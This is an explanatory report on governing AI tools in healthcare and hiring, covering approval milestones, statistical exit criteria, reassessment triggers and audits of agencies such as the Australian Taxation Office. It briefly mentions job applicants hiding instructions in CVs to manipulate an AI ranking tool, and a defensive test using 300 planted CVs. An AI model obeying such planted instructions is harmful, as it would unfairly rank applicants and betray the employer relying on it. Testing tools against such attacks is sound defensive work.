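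Published guidance also focuses on the early phases. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review of 25 frameworks for clinical AI, of which 84% covered planning, 52% covered fitting the tool into clinical work and 24% covered improvement after deployment. A team that copies its milestones from one of these frameworks will probably get good questions for the concept phase but may have to write its own for the pilot.

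*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) collects recommendations that recurred across 29 publications. Several of these publications recommend a silent evaluation before a tool affects patients, and a way to abort an update that causes major errors. In the hiring case, a silent evaluation can reveal problems that old files don't contain, such as applicants who have started hiding instructions in their CVs because they have heard that employers use AI.

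Comparing the silent rankings with recruiters' decisions is harder to interpret than checking a sepsis model's predictions against whether patients develop sepsis. The recruiters may also mark down career breaks, and a tool that did the same could show perfect agreement with them. The team therefore also needs the paired tests, which don't treat past decisions as correct.

A silent evaluation also can't show how people will respond to the output. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human-factors centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, described simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI drafts. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Recruiters checking summaries may do better or worse, so the invented pilot repeats the planted-error test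 from their training.

A technique that reduced bias on old data may also reduce it less in live use. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published before the end of November 2022. Most reported that their method reduced bias, but all 35 used past records, and none tested it in clinical care. A supplier can reasonably cite such a study at the development milestone, but at the pilot milestone the employer should ask for results from its own pilot.

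### Duke Health's checkpoints

Duke Health, the hospital system of Duke University in North Carolina, has used milestones of this kind since January 2021 under the name Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. Nicoleta Economou, who directs the programme, told Chiscop-Head in an interview for Duke that Duke Health previously relied on project teams to check their own work. The founders borrowed the idea of checkpoints from medical device regulation. A committee now reviews the tools with help from three specialised subcommittees, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*.

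Gadhoumi and colleagues describe four project phases. For example, a team might build a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. In model development, the team measures the model's accuracy on past patients and checks whether it works on data outside the training set. In silent evaluation, the model scores current patients but sends no alerts to clinicians. In effectiveness evaluation, a small group of clinicians receives the alerts, and the team compares performance and adoption with an existing standard. In general deployment, more clinicians receive the alerts, and the team regularly checks whether performance has drifted.

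The order matters because each phase exposes more patients to any mistake and tests something the previous phase couldn't. A model could pass the silent evaluation and still fail in the next phase because nurses already knew which patients were getting worse, or because the alerts arrived during a shift change.

A draft list for fast-track reviews, Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), gives the evidence that teams can offer under headings such as clinical value and safety, fairness, usability and transparency. It includes:

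- an overall assessment of risks and benefits, covering false alarms, missed cases and made-up output
- results on safety, effectiveness and fairness from prospective data, meaning data collected after the test began
- a check of the tool against a small, representative group of patients, for example by reading their charts
- an assessment of the quality of the incoming data, including what is missing
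- a training plan, screenshots of the interface and a fact sheet for users
- a monitoring plan, with measures of performance, fairness and adoption, and criteria for updating or retiring the tool

The retirement criteria are a particularly good idea because the team has to propose what would end the tool's use before clinicians have come to depend on it. At a later checkpoint, Duke Health asks for a monitoring report on the tool's performance, clinical effect and adoption, and another check on a small group of patients (*Sustained Impact Checkpoint*, 2024).

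Neither list contains a pass mark. Both describe "potential supportive evidence", and the committee judges whether it is enough. The committee needs some freedom, since a sepsis alert and a tool that summarises notes can't be held to the same error rate. But without a number, a committee can rationalise accepting a weak result, and a team can't know in advance what it has to achieve. Duke could keep the flexibility by having each team propose its own pass marks and the committee approve them before testing starts.

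*A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality…* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reported 52 models under management. In the undated interview with Chiscop-Head, Economou said the portfolio had about 60 tools, about 40 of them registered. Duke has made registration compulsory for any algorithm that may affect patient care, but Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* is also undated, so the rule may predate the interview. By March 2026 Economou counted more than 100 algorithms, according to Healthcare Innovation. That total includes tools for summarising notes, communicating with patients and running operations, so it may cover more kinds of software than the 2022 count of 52 prediction models.

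These totals measure the committee's workload. To judge the checkpoints, readers would also want to know how many tools they stopped or changed. Duke's implementation guide, *Translating ethical and quality principles for the effective, safe and fair development*, illustrates its process with four technologies at different phases and concludes that the process can make algorithms safer, fairer and more effective. Four examples chosen by the institution can explain the process, but they are weak evidence of how often it changes the outcome.

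In one example Economou gave Chiscop-Head, the committee helped a team test whether its model needed a demographic variable, and the team removed the variable before the model reached the clinic. Economou said this eliminated a bias against a specific group of patients. The committee has also questioned other teams about social and demographic inputs that their tools may not have needed.

Duke has stopped at least one project after a pilot. A start-up offered to summarise faxed referrals so that staff could schedule specialist appointments faster. Duke ran a small trial with little technical integration and let the scheduling staff judge the results. The summaries weren't good enough to save time. This account comes from Censinet's *Building Effective AI Governance in Health Care*, a vendor's summary of an interview with Eric Poon, Duke's chief health information officer.

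Duke Cancer Institute piloted an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line, and the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. The institute is now extending the agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). As an exit criterion, that figure would need to be paired with another measure, such as the share of urgent calls that reached a nurse in time, because fewer calls would also reach nurses if the line went unanswered.

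*How to Balance AI Adoption with Governance* (Wicklund, 2025) quotes Poon as saying, "We don't ask for a mountain of evidence up front", and that Duke wants to "fail often and fail fast". Economou sounds stricter in *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care* (Hujber), saying that Duke does not proceed if a tool creates more risk than benefit. The two positions are compatible if the evidence required grows with the number of people exposed. A trial in which a few schedulers read summaries of faxes can start with little evidence, but a sepsis alert for every ward needs more before it starts.

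Another large health system has published its decisions as well as its workload. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. The system no longer needed the retired tools, so the retirements don't count as safety stops. The decision not to deploy at least shows that the reviewers could reject a tool.

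The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which Duke staff helped to form, puts more emphasis on separating roles. It has a form for each of three checkpoints and distinguishes a reporter, who supplies the evidence, from a reviewer, who assesses it (CHAI, 2025). The same person therefore shouldn't both write the test report and declare it satisfactory. Separating the roles doesn't guarantee independence, however. In the sample entries, which are for a model that predicts asthma attacks in children, the reviewer is at Mayo Clinic, where the development team also works.

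### A numerical exit criterion

The hypothetical team's criterion for past applications includes a ratio, a sample size and the lower end of an interval, because a bad tool could pass by luck if the criterion included only the ratio.

Suppose the tool ranks 30% of applicants without a career break high enough for recruiters to read their applications on the first day, but only 24% of applicants with one. The ratio of these selection rates is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80. American employers may recognise 0.80 from the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978 that compares selection rates by race, sex or ethnic group. The employer in this example uses the same figure for career breaks.

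A different batch of applicants would give a slightly different ratio. A 95% interval shows how far chance alone could plausibly have moved it; if the team repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true ratio. Let p₁ and p₂ be the selection rates of people without and with a career break, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people in each group. With R = p₂ ÷ p₁, a standard approximation is:

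**interval = exp( ln R ± 1.96 × √[ (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂) ] )**

The formula works with logarithms because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no fixed ceiling above 1, so its uncertainty is lopsided. For 400 people in each group, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The square root is √(0.70/120 + 0.76/96) = 0.117.
2. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.230.
3. The logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223, so the interval on the logarithmic scale runs from −0.453 to 0.007.
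4. Converting back with the exponential function gives 0.64 to 1.01.

The next table repeats the calculation with the same selection rates and different numbers of people.

| People in each group | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.42 to 1.53 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.64 to 1.01 |
| 1,600 | 0.80 | 0.71 to 0.90 |

With 400 people in each group, the result is compatible with a tool that treats both groups equally, but also with one that selects people with career breaks at less than two-thirds of the others' rate. With 1,600 in each group, equal treatment no longer plausibly explains the result. The tool fails the team's criterion in every row because the lower end of the interval is always below 0.80.

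Suppose the criterion had required only "a ratio of at least 0.80". A tool whose true ratio is 0.70 would pass about one time in seven with 400 people in each group, and about three times in ten with 100. A criterion of "no statistically significant difference" would be worse, because a team that wanted to launch could make a pass more likely by testing fewer people. The same selection rates would pass with 400 people in each group, because the interval includes 1, and fail with 1,600.

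Using the lower end of the interval removes that incentive, because a small test produces an interval so wide that the tool fails. But a good tool can also fail this way. A tool that selects 30% of both groups in the long run would pass only about half the time with 400 people in each group, and about 98% of the time with 1,600. The milestone therefore sets a required sample size so that a good tool is unlikely to fail by chance, and uses the lower bound to protect applicants from a tool that passes by chance.

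The employer gets about 700 applicants with career breaks a year, so it needs well over two years of past applications to reach 1,600. Adding more people without breaks helps much less. With 400 people who have a break and 4,700 who don't, the interval still runs from 0.67 to 0.96, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. If the employer has kept only one year of files, it should decide before it sees the ratio whether to extend the silent evaluation, drop the ranking, or openly accept weaker evidence for a smaller pilot.

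The formula also assumes that each result is independent, so the analyst keeps only one application from anyone who applied for several vacancies. The interval is still an approximation, because applicants for the same vacancy compete for the same places near the top.

The team can't tell from a low ratio why it is low. People with career breaks might meet fewer of the published criteria, in which case the tool could be applying those criteria correctly. The team can check this more directly with paired tests, which also need fewer cases, and it can write as many as it likes. Suppose that across 300 pairs the break lowers an applicant's rank by 1 place on average, and that the changes in rank have a standard deviation of 15 places. The margin of error is 1.96 × 15 ÷ √300, or 1.7 places, so the upper end of the interval is 2.7 and the tool passes. If the average drop were 2 places, the upper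 end would be 3.7 and the tool would fail.

A small average loss can still include a few large falls. If 294 pairs didn't move and 6 fell by 50 places each, the average loss would also be 1 place. The team should therefore read the pairs that fell furthest, one by one, before anyone signs.

### How milestones fail

A milestone can have all the right fields and still never stop a project. The most common reason is that people choose the criterion after seeing the result, which they may do without noticing. Suppose the lower end of the hiring tool's interval comes out at 0.76, and someone then sets the pass mark at 0.75, saying that this was always the realistic target. An auditor can check the file history for this. A pass mark dated after the test report is a bad sign, as is one just below the result.

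Sometimes a criterion is wrong, and a rule against changing it would force a team to act on a mistake. The hypothetical employer lets someone who hasn't seen the results approve a change. The old criterion stays in the file with the reason for replacing it, and the team tests the tool against the new one on fresh applications.

Who decides, and what they stand to lose, also matters. Parker, Economou and Silcox (2024), in *AI Governance in Health Systems*, worked with six US health systems and interviewed others. In some, the person whose budget paid for the tool made the final decision; in others, a review group or senior executives did. Some review groups could veto a tool, while others could only advise. If reviewers advised against a tool that decision-makers considered a high priority, the reviewers might then have to help find ways to reduce its risks. That can be sensible, but it can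 also mean that the reviewers' objections become a list of tasks while the launch date stays the same. The milestone record should therefore show the reviewers' recommendation separately from the decision.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied workers at technology companies whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get ethics prioritised in companies organised around product launches, and their results were hard to express in the metrics those companies rewarded. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a concern could put a worker at considerable personal risk, especially someone from a marginalised background. The study relies on the workers' own accounts, so it can't show how often launch pressure changed a decision, but it suggests that reviewers need protection from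 personal risk as well as a formal role.

The simplest way to test a reviewer's independence is to ask what happens to them if the project stops. If the invented employer's internal auditor reported to the head of recruitment, or had a bonus that depended on the launch, the auditor would have a strong reason not to use the right to refuse. The auditor should report to someone outside recruitment and be able to take disagreements to someone above the project's sponsor. M-25-21 requires an independent reviewer, but that reviewer could still work for the executive who wants the tool launched.

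Complete separation has drawbacks. A reviewer who knows nothing about recruitment may accept a poor explanation because it sounds technical, and small organisations may not have anyone to spare. Parker and colleagues found governance teams of one to three people, whose assessments sometimes relied more on the developer's performance figures. Duke's committee includes people with practical responsibility for technology, such as Poon, who is a co-chair and the health system's chief health information officer. Such people know where tools fail, but they may also have sponsored some of the tools they review. An organisation can use their knowledge and still give the final power to refuse a tool to someone without a stake in it.

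Conditions are easy to forget once the tool is running. For example, the hiring pilot might start on condition that the supplier fixes the tool's handling of two-column CVs within six weeks. In week six, the supplier might ask for another month, and by then the recruiters like the summaries. If the approval continues anyway, the condition is no longer binding. The employer should make the approval lapse on the due date unless the auditor has seen evidence of the fix. An outsider can check for this failure by asking for a list of open conditions and their original due dates.

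Money already spent also makes a project hard to stop. The hiring tool should save 300 hours of reading a year. Suppose licences, testing and monitoring cost as much each year as 400 hours of a recruiter's time. The employer then loses the equivalent of 100 hours a year, however much it paid to set the tool up. It might still keep the tool because strong applicants hear back sooner, but it would have to state that faster replies are worth 100 hours a year. The decision paper should leave out past spending because it isn't a reason to continue.

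The contract can make a project easier to stop. An employer could pay for the pilot separately and keep the right to leave if the tool misses the exit criteria, which would also give the supplier a reason to help with the tests. If the employer signs for three years before the pilot, the pilot's result becomes almost irrelevant. Duke's small fax trial was also easier to stop because there was little integration to undo.

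A pilot can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The three months end during a busy hiring round, nobody wants to take the tool away, and two more recruiters ask for access. A year later, the tool handles every vacancy under an approval meant for 750 applications. The warning signs are easy to find: an end date that has passed or never existed, a growing number of users, and staff who no longer remember the old process.

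The best protection is technical. The invented employer's software removes the recruiters' access when the approval expires, so use stops unless someone decides to continue it. The employer also keeps the old process working throughout the pilot. Amsterdam ended its pilot of a welfare-fraud model when the results disappointed, but an employer that had already reassigned its recruiters would find that much harder.

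Finally, someone should look at the decisions across many projects. If one project in five has a serious problem by the time it reaches a milestone, ten approvals in a row would happen by chance about one time in nine, so they prove little. Forty in a row would happen by chance about one time in 7,500. A run that long could still have an innocent explanation, such as good advice that turned weak projects away before the formal review, but the reviewers should then be able to name some of those projects and say what became of them.

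## Reassessing a system once it is in use

Approval at a milestone covers the version, users and applicants that the team tested. A few months later, the software may look the same but behave differently because the supplier has updated the model or applicants have changed how they write. Reassessing the system means checking whether the old evidence still applies, which doesn't always require repeating every test.

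### Why an approval goes out of date

Tests before launch can't fully predict what happens afterwards. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that data shift over time, users adapt to a system's outputs, and people find new uses for it. Suppliers and staff also change the system. The table gives a signal of each kind of change for the invented hiring tool.

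| What changes | Example | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Applicants start writing their CVs with AI, so the CVs become more alike | Ranks move more than before when the tool runs twice on the same vacancy |
| Users' habits | Recruiters stop opening low-ranked applications | The monthly log shows more unopened rejections |
| Underlying model | The supplier replaces the language model | The version number changes, or the tool gives different answers on a fixed set of test applications |
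| Tools | An agent gains access to the web | The permission list has a new entry, or the log shows a call to an unfamiliar tool |
| Task or population | A manager uses the tool for technicians' posts | The log contains job codes that the statement of intended use doesn't list |

The fixed test set can help detect when a supplier changes a hosted model without changing its name. In the invented example, the team keeps 100 made-up applications that the supplier has never seen and runs them through the tool every week. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the team first ran the set ten times on the approved version to learn how much variation is normal.

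The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes two ways to measure how much a modified model has changed. One directly compares the model's answers or capabilities before and after the change, and the other uses proxies based on how someone altered it. An employer can usually use only the first, because it rarely knows how the supplier altered the model.

A system can also get worse when nobody has changed it, for example because a system that feeds it has been updated. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital where one model rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. An update makes the first model more accurate for elderly patients. But the second model now receives ratings that mean something slightly different from the ones it was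 tested on, so its alarms may become less reliable. The owner of a system should therefore keep a list of the systems that feed it and ask to be told when they are updated.

### The Epic sepsis model

When a system moves to a new population, the evidence that it works can be out of date on the first day. Epic, a US maker of electronic health records, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

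*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model would have raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%, and about seven in eight of the stays it flagged did not involve sepsis.

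Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Changing the alert threshold alters the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it can't improve the area under the curve, which is calculated across all thresholds. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis.

In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic was revising its sepsis model, including its definition of when sepsis begins, and was advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) later found that the original model did about as well as chance on predictions made before clinicians began to suspect sepsis. The model seems to have drawn partly on the clinicians' suspicions.

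The 2021 figures describe an old version of Epic's model in one health system, so they can't establish how well the current model works, but they show why a hospital needs its own results before launch. Alerts would have kept arriving in Michigan whether or not they were any good, and a hospital with only Epic's figures would have had no reason to doubt the alerts.

### Choosing the triggers

Reassessment triggers can be dates, changes or events. A date trigger reopens an approval after a fixed period, even if nobody has noticed a problem, so it suits slow changes such as a shift in how applicants write. A change trigger applies when someone plans to alter the system or its use, and it works only if that person tells the assessor. An event trigger applies after something has happened, such as a complaint or a failed test. It can reveal problems nobody predicted, but often only after they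 have harmed someone.

To choose among date, change and event triggers, a team can ask who would learn of each change first. The supplier knows about a new model in advance, so the contract should require notice, which then acts as a change trigger. Recruiters can become careless without anyone reporting it, so the team needs to keep a log and set a limit that counts as an event when exceeded. Date triggers cover changes that the other two miss.

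NIST's *Measure*, another part of its playbook, recommends that teams document a suitable interval between checks but doesn't specify one. Teams can set it by estimating how many people a hidden fault could affect before the next check. About 700 people with a career gap apply to the invented employer each year, so a fault that appeared just after an annual review could affect all 700. Monthly tests would reduce that to about 58. The paired tests run automatically, so a monthly check takes little work. Interviewing recruiters takes longer, so the team does it twice a year.

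Monitoring more measures also produces more false alarms. Suppose the team tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of crossing its limit by chance in any month. At least one will do so in about 64% of months, and staff will soon stop investigating. If the team rechecks each of these measures on fresh cases and acts only when it crosses its limit again, false alarms fall to about 5% of months. The team should not wait for a second crossing when the first could mean serious harm.

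Revenue NSW, which collects fines and taxes for the Australian state of New South Wales, shows what can happen without firm triggers for reassessment. It can issue garnishee orders, which require a bank or employer to pay a person's debt from that person's account or wages. According to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW The lawfulness of its garnishee order process*, the agency has used technology to issue large numbers of these orders every day since 2016, with varying degrees of automation.

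The agency prepared a detailed risk assessment of this automation in 2023, after outside reviews. It had not revisited the assessment when auditors looked in 2025, according to the Audit Office of New South Wales' *Revenue NSW's administration of hardship assistance* (2025). Some of the agency's risk assessments also had incomplete ratings and too little detail about safeguards.

The same audit examined a model that estimates which people are vulnerable so that Revenue NSW can remove them from the queue for garnishee orders. The model's accuracy in tests fell from 97% in July 2021 to 83% in April 2025. The agency tested the model regularly and reported the results to an internal group, but it had never set a target that would define a failing result.

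The fall could reflect a worse model, a different population or a different test. A single accuracy figure also combines two different errors, and each needs its own limit. If the model wrongly marks someone as vulnerable, the state may collect a debt late, but if it misses a vulnerable person, that person may lose money they need for food. The auditors recommended that by October 2026 the responsible department make sure every tool has a current risk assessment and document the accuracy it expects.

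### Evidence with an expiry date

A supplier's update may affect only some tests. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register that lists, for each piece of evidence, a review date, an optional expiry date, the exact configuration tested, and the components the evidence depends on. When a component changes, the effect on the evidence depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relies on that component. The table gives the proposal's default rules.

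| Size of the change | Evidence that depends critically on the component | Evidence for which the component is relevant | Evidence for which it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |
| Minor | Retest | Review | Still valid |
| Patch | Review | Still valid | Still valid |

Evidence marked "review" needs a person to confirm that it still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing approval until a set deadline, but it can't support giving the system more authority. Evidence marked "invalid" can't support any approval, and whoever approved the system must reconsider that decision. An approval can't last longer than the evidence it depends on. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest.

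In the hiring tool, the security test depends critically on the language model. Hidden instructions did not improve the rank of any of the 300 planted CVs. The calculation Srivastava uses shows that 299 trials without a successful attack are enough to put the true success rate below 1% with 95% confidence, provided the trials are independent and resemble real use. A major change of model invalidates that result. The check that the log correctly records opened applications hardly depends on the model, so a short review is enough after such a change.

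The main difficulty is deciding whether a change is minor. A supplier may call an update minor because it took little work, even if the tool now ranks people differently. The employer should treat every new model as a major change until its own comparison shows otherwise. Many small changes can also add up to a large one. The register doesn't track this accumulation, but Srivastava advises organisations to set their own limit on it.

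R-BED is an untested proposal. Srivastava applies it only to an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds, and acknowledges that nobody has shown that it improves decisions or that organisations can afford to maintain the records. A simple version, which gives each test report an expiry date and a list of components, would cost little to try.

### Changes approved in advance

An organisation can do part of a reassessment before a system changes. For medical devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan with three parts: the modifications the manufacturer intends to make; the methods for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original device.

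When the manufacturer later wants to change the device, it first checks whether the plan specifies that change, then whether it has followed the plan's methods and met the plan's performance limits. If both are true, it records the change and needs no new application. Otherwise it must work out whether the change requires a new application, which it usually does.

The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, gives a hypothetical example in which software highlights possible cancers in images taken with a special drug. The plan allows retraining to make detection faster, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. Sensitivity is the share of real cancers the software finds, and specificity is the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves unmarked. Retraining makes the software 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, so the manufacturer can release the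 new version. To use the software with a different dose of the drug, the manufacturer must apply again, because the plan did not include that change.

The FDA advises manufacturers to include in their plan only a limited number of specific changes that they can test. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. A plan that allowed "improvements to the model" would have the same weakness as a vague statement of intended use.

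In the impact assessment, the team compares each modified version with the original and considers the combined effect of the changes. Suppose the hiring tool has five updates in a year, and each moves applicants with a career break down another 0.8 places. If the team compares each version only with the one before, every update appears to be within the milestone's limit of 3 places. Compared with the original, the fifth update leaves these applicants 4 places lower, which exceeds the limit.

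EU law has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the AI Act's requirements). A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. It excludes changes in systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined those changes in advance and had them assessed.

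CERRE applies the definition to a retailer whose system ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose existing staff for promotion, and adds attendance records and video analysis, the change is probably substantial. The case is less clear if the retailer extends the system to all its vacancies, retrains it on the latest year of applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off using the vendor's own settings. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, whether the change is substantial depends partly on whether the initial assessment covered such a replacement.

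Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system, so a buyer should ask which changes the original assessment covers. CERRE notes that providers have a strategic choice about how much to cover. A narrow assessment is easier to complete but leaves more later changes for someone to reassess. CERRE prepared its analysis with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how regulators define a substantial modification. The Commission is still preparing its own guidelines.

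A new assessment can build on the earlier one. As CERRE explains, the AI Act's concept of substantial modification draws on EU product safety law, and under the general guidance on that law a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the modification didn't affect. R-BED's list of dependencies would help identify those aspects.

Article 72 of the AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written post-market monitoring plan, collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. These duties apply to hiring systems from December 2027, subject to the longer deadlines for systems already in use. The 2026 amendment removed the requirement to base the plan on a Commission template, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm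 Paul, Weiss. Providers can therefore fit the plan to the product, but buyers will find it harder to compare plans.

### What to record before launch

An organisation can't always reconstruct later what it failed to record at the start. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, using the example of automated driving. California required companies testing automated cars to report "disengagements", or times when the automated system stopped driving. Companies tested on different routes, so nobody could tell from the counts whose cars were safer. National crash reports have a related problem, because they don't include how many miles each company's cars drove.

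Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should decide before launch which claims they may later need to support, and then collect the data those claims require. Their work is a position paper, and they say its application to other fields needs more study, but the same problem would arise in hiring. If complaints about the invented tool rise from 10 in March to 20 in April, the tool may have become worse or the number of applicants may have doubled, and the developer can't tell which without a count of applicants.

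For each application, the team therefore logs the model version, the rank, when a recruiter opened it, and the decision with its reason. For comparison, the team also picks 6 of the employer's 60 clerical vacancies a year at random and handles them without the tool. At 2 minutes saved per application, this gives up 30 of the 300 hours the tool should save. The team can use these vacancies to measure how long recruiters now take without the tool, but not to compare fairness reliably, because only about 70 of the applicants have career gaps.

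The team should also choose its definition of fairness before launch. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants were more often wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated, meaning that a given score implied a similar rate of reoffending in each group. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, and more data would not have settled which one mattered.

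### Triggers for the invented tool

The table lists the hypothetical employer's triggers after full deployment.

| Trigger | Kind | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months since the last approval | Date | Access ends unless the employer renews the approval | Head of recruitment and internal auditor |
| Supplier announces a new model | Change | Repeat every test that depends on the model before switching | Testing lead |
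| A manager wants to add a type of post | Change | Run the test for new posts in the statement's annex | Head of recruitment |
| The tool would gain access to new data or software | Change | Block access until testers have tried to make the tool exceed its limits | IT security lead |
| The fixed test set gives unexpected answers | Event | Stop the ranking that day and ask the supplier what changed | Testing lead |
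| Recruiters reject more than 2% of applications unopened in a month | Event | Hide the ranks and find out why | Recruitment manager |
| A career break costs 3 places or more, and a repeat test confirms it | Event | Stop the ranking and identify affected applicants | Testing lead |

Suppose the supplier announces on 1 September that it will withdraw the current language model on 31 October. The employer can't refuse, and it has approved only the old model. In the first week, the testing lead runs the fixed set on both models and reads the applications whose ranks differ most. Over the next two weeks, the team repeats the paired tests, the security test and the test on past applications. For the remaining five weeks or so, the new model silently ranks live applications while recruiters continue to use the old one.

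That is shorter than the original three-month silent evaluation, so even if the new model passes, the employer first approves it for only four recruiters. Suppose instead that it fails because, across 300 pairs, the upper end of the interval for a career break is 4.1 places, above the limit of 3. That result is just as bad for applicants when a deadline gives everyone a reason to accept it. The team rewrites the tool's instructions and tests them on new pairs, so that it can't tune them to fit the old ones. If the tool still hasn't passed on 31 October, recruiters go back to reading applications without it.

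The employer can manage this. Losing the tool adds about 25 hours of reading a month, or roughly 2 hours for each of the 12 recruiters. It also delays replies to strong applicants, which is a real drawback. A better contract would require 90 days' notice and access to both models during that time.

### Suspending or retiring a system

A system that people rely on is hard to switch off, so the employer should plan how to do it while the old process still works. The plan names someone who can suspend the tool immediately, without calling a meeting, and sets out how work will continue. Handling the six vacancies without the tool keeps recruiters in practice. Otherwise, the employer might discover during an emergency that new recruiters have never read 150 applications unaided.

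A partial suspension is sometimes enough. If the ranking fails but the summaries still pass their tests, the employer can hide the ranks and keep the summaries. For vacancies in progress, recruiters should reread the applications they rejected while the fault was present, because turning off the tool doesn't help applicants it has already harmed. The testing lead uses the logs to find these applicants, and the employer tells them if the fault may have affected their outcome.

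Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. R-BED's default rules are more specific. If a serious harm occurs, the system stops until someone has reviewed it. The system also stops if a safeguard fails a retest and was the only barrier against the harm. If there were other barriers, a higher authority must decide what to do.

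Stopping the software can be unsafe. If Revenue NSW switched off its vulnerability model and kept issuing garnishee orders, a larger number of vulnerable people could lose money. It would need to pause the orders as well, or have staff check each person first. A hospital that turns off a useful sepsis alert needs nurses to check patients more often. The plan should therefore describe how to carry on the whole task safely while the software is off.

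A suspended tool should return only after it passes the tests it failed, with the same limits as before. The hypothetical employer also gives the supplier 60 days to repair the tool and retires it if the supplier misses that deadline, so that the employer doesn't keep paying for software nobody uses.

When the employer retires the tool, it removes the tool's access to its files and has the supplier delete applicants' data. It keeps the approvals, test reports and reasons for past decisions for as long as an applicant could bring a claim. It also looks for old rankings elsewhere, such as in a manager's spreadsheet of reserve candidates, where they could still influence who gets the next job.

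## Whether organisations carry out the assessments they require

Many organisations have rules much like the invented employer's, but an outsider can't tell from a rule whether anyone follows it. They would need to check whether staff did the assessment, whether they finished it before the decision it should have informed, and whether anyone acted on it. An organisation could pass the first check and fail the other two, as the invented employer would if it wrote every tool's impact assessment a month after launch and never opened it again.

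The best evidence comes from public auditors, who can demand internal files. Government agencies also publish inventories, which cover more systems but rely on self-reporting. Private companies rarely have to disclose their files, so most of what follows concerns governments.

### The Australian Taxation Office

In 2025 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reported on how the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) manages its AI. The auditors checked whether the 43 models that the ATO had built and was running on 14 May 2024 had the data ethics assessment that ATO policy requires. By August 2024 the ATO had finished two assessments, which together covered 11 models. The other 32 models (74%) had none.

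That percentage overstates how often the ATO broke its own rule. Since January 2022 the rule has applied to new or significantly changed models, and some of the 43 models were older than that. The table groups the 43 using the auditors' counts, except for the third row, which was calculated by subtraction.

| Models in use | Number | Assessed | Not assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New since January 2022 | 22 | 10 | 12 |
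| Older, but significantly changed according to the ATO | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other older models | 19 | 1 | 18 |
| Total | 43 | 11 | 32 |

The ATO interpreted the rule as applying to 24 models, and staff missed the assessment for 14 of them, or 58%. The auditors pointed out that the ATO's own guidance counts updates to a model or its data as significant changes, which would extend the rule to more of the older models and raise the share back towards 74%. The ATO replied that an update counts only if it could affect the ethical risks.

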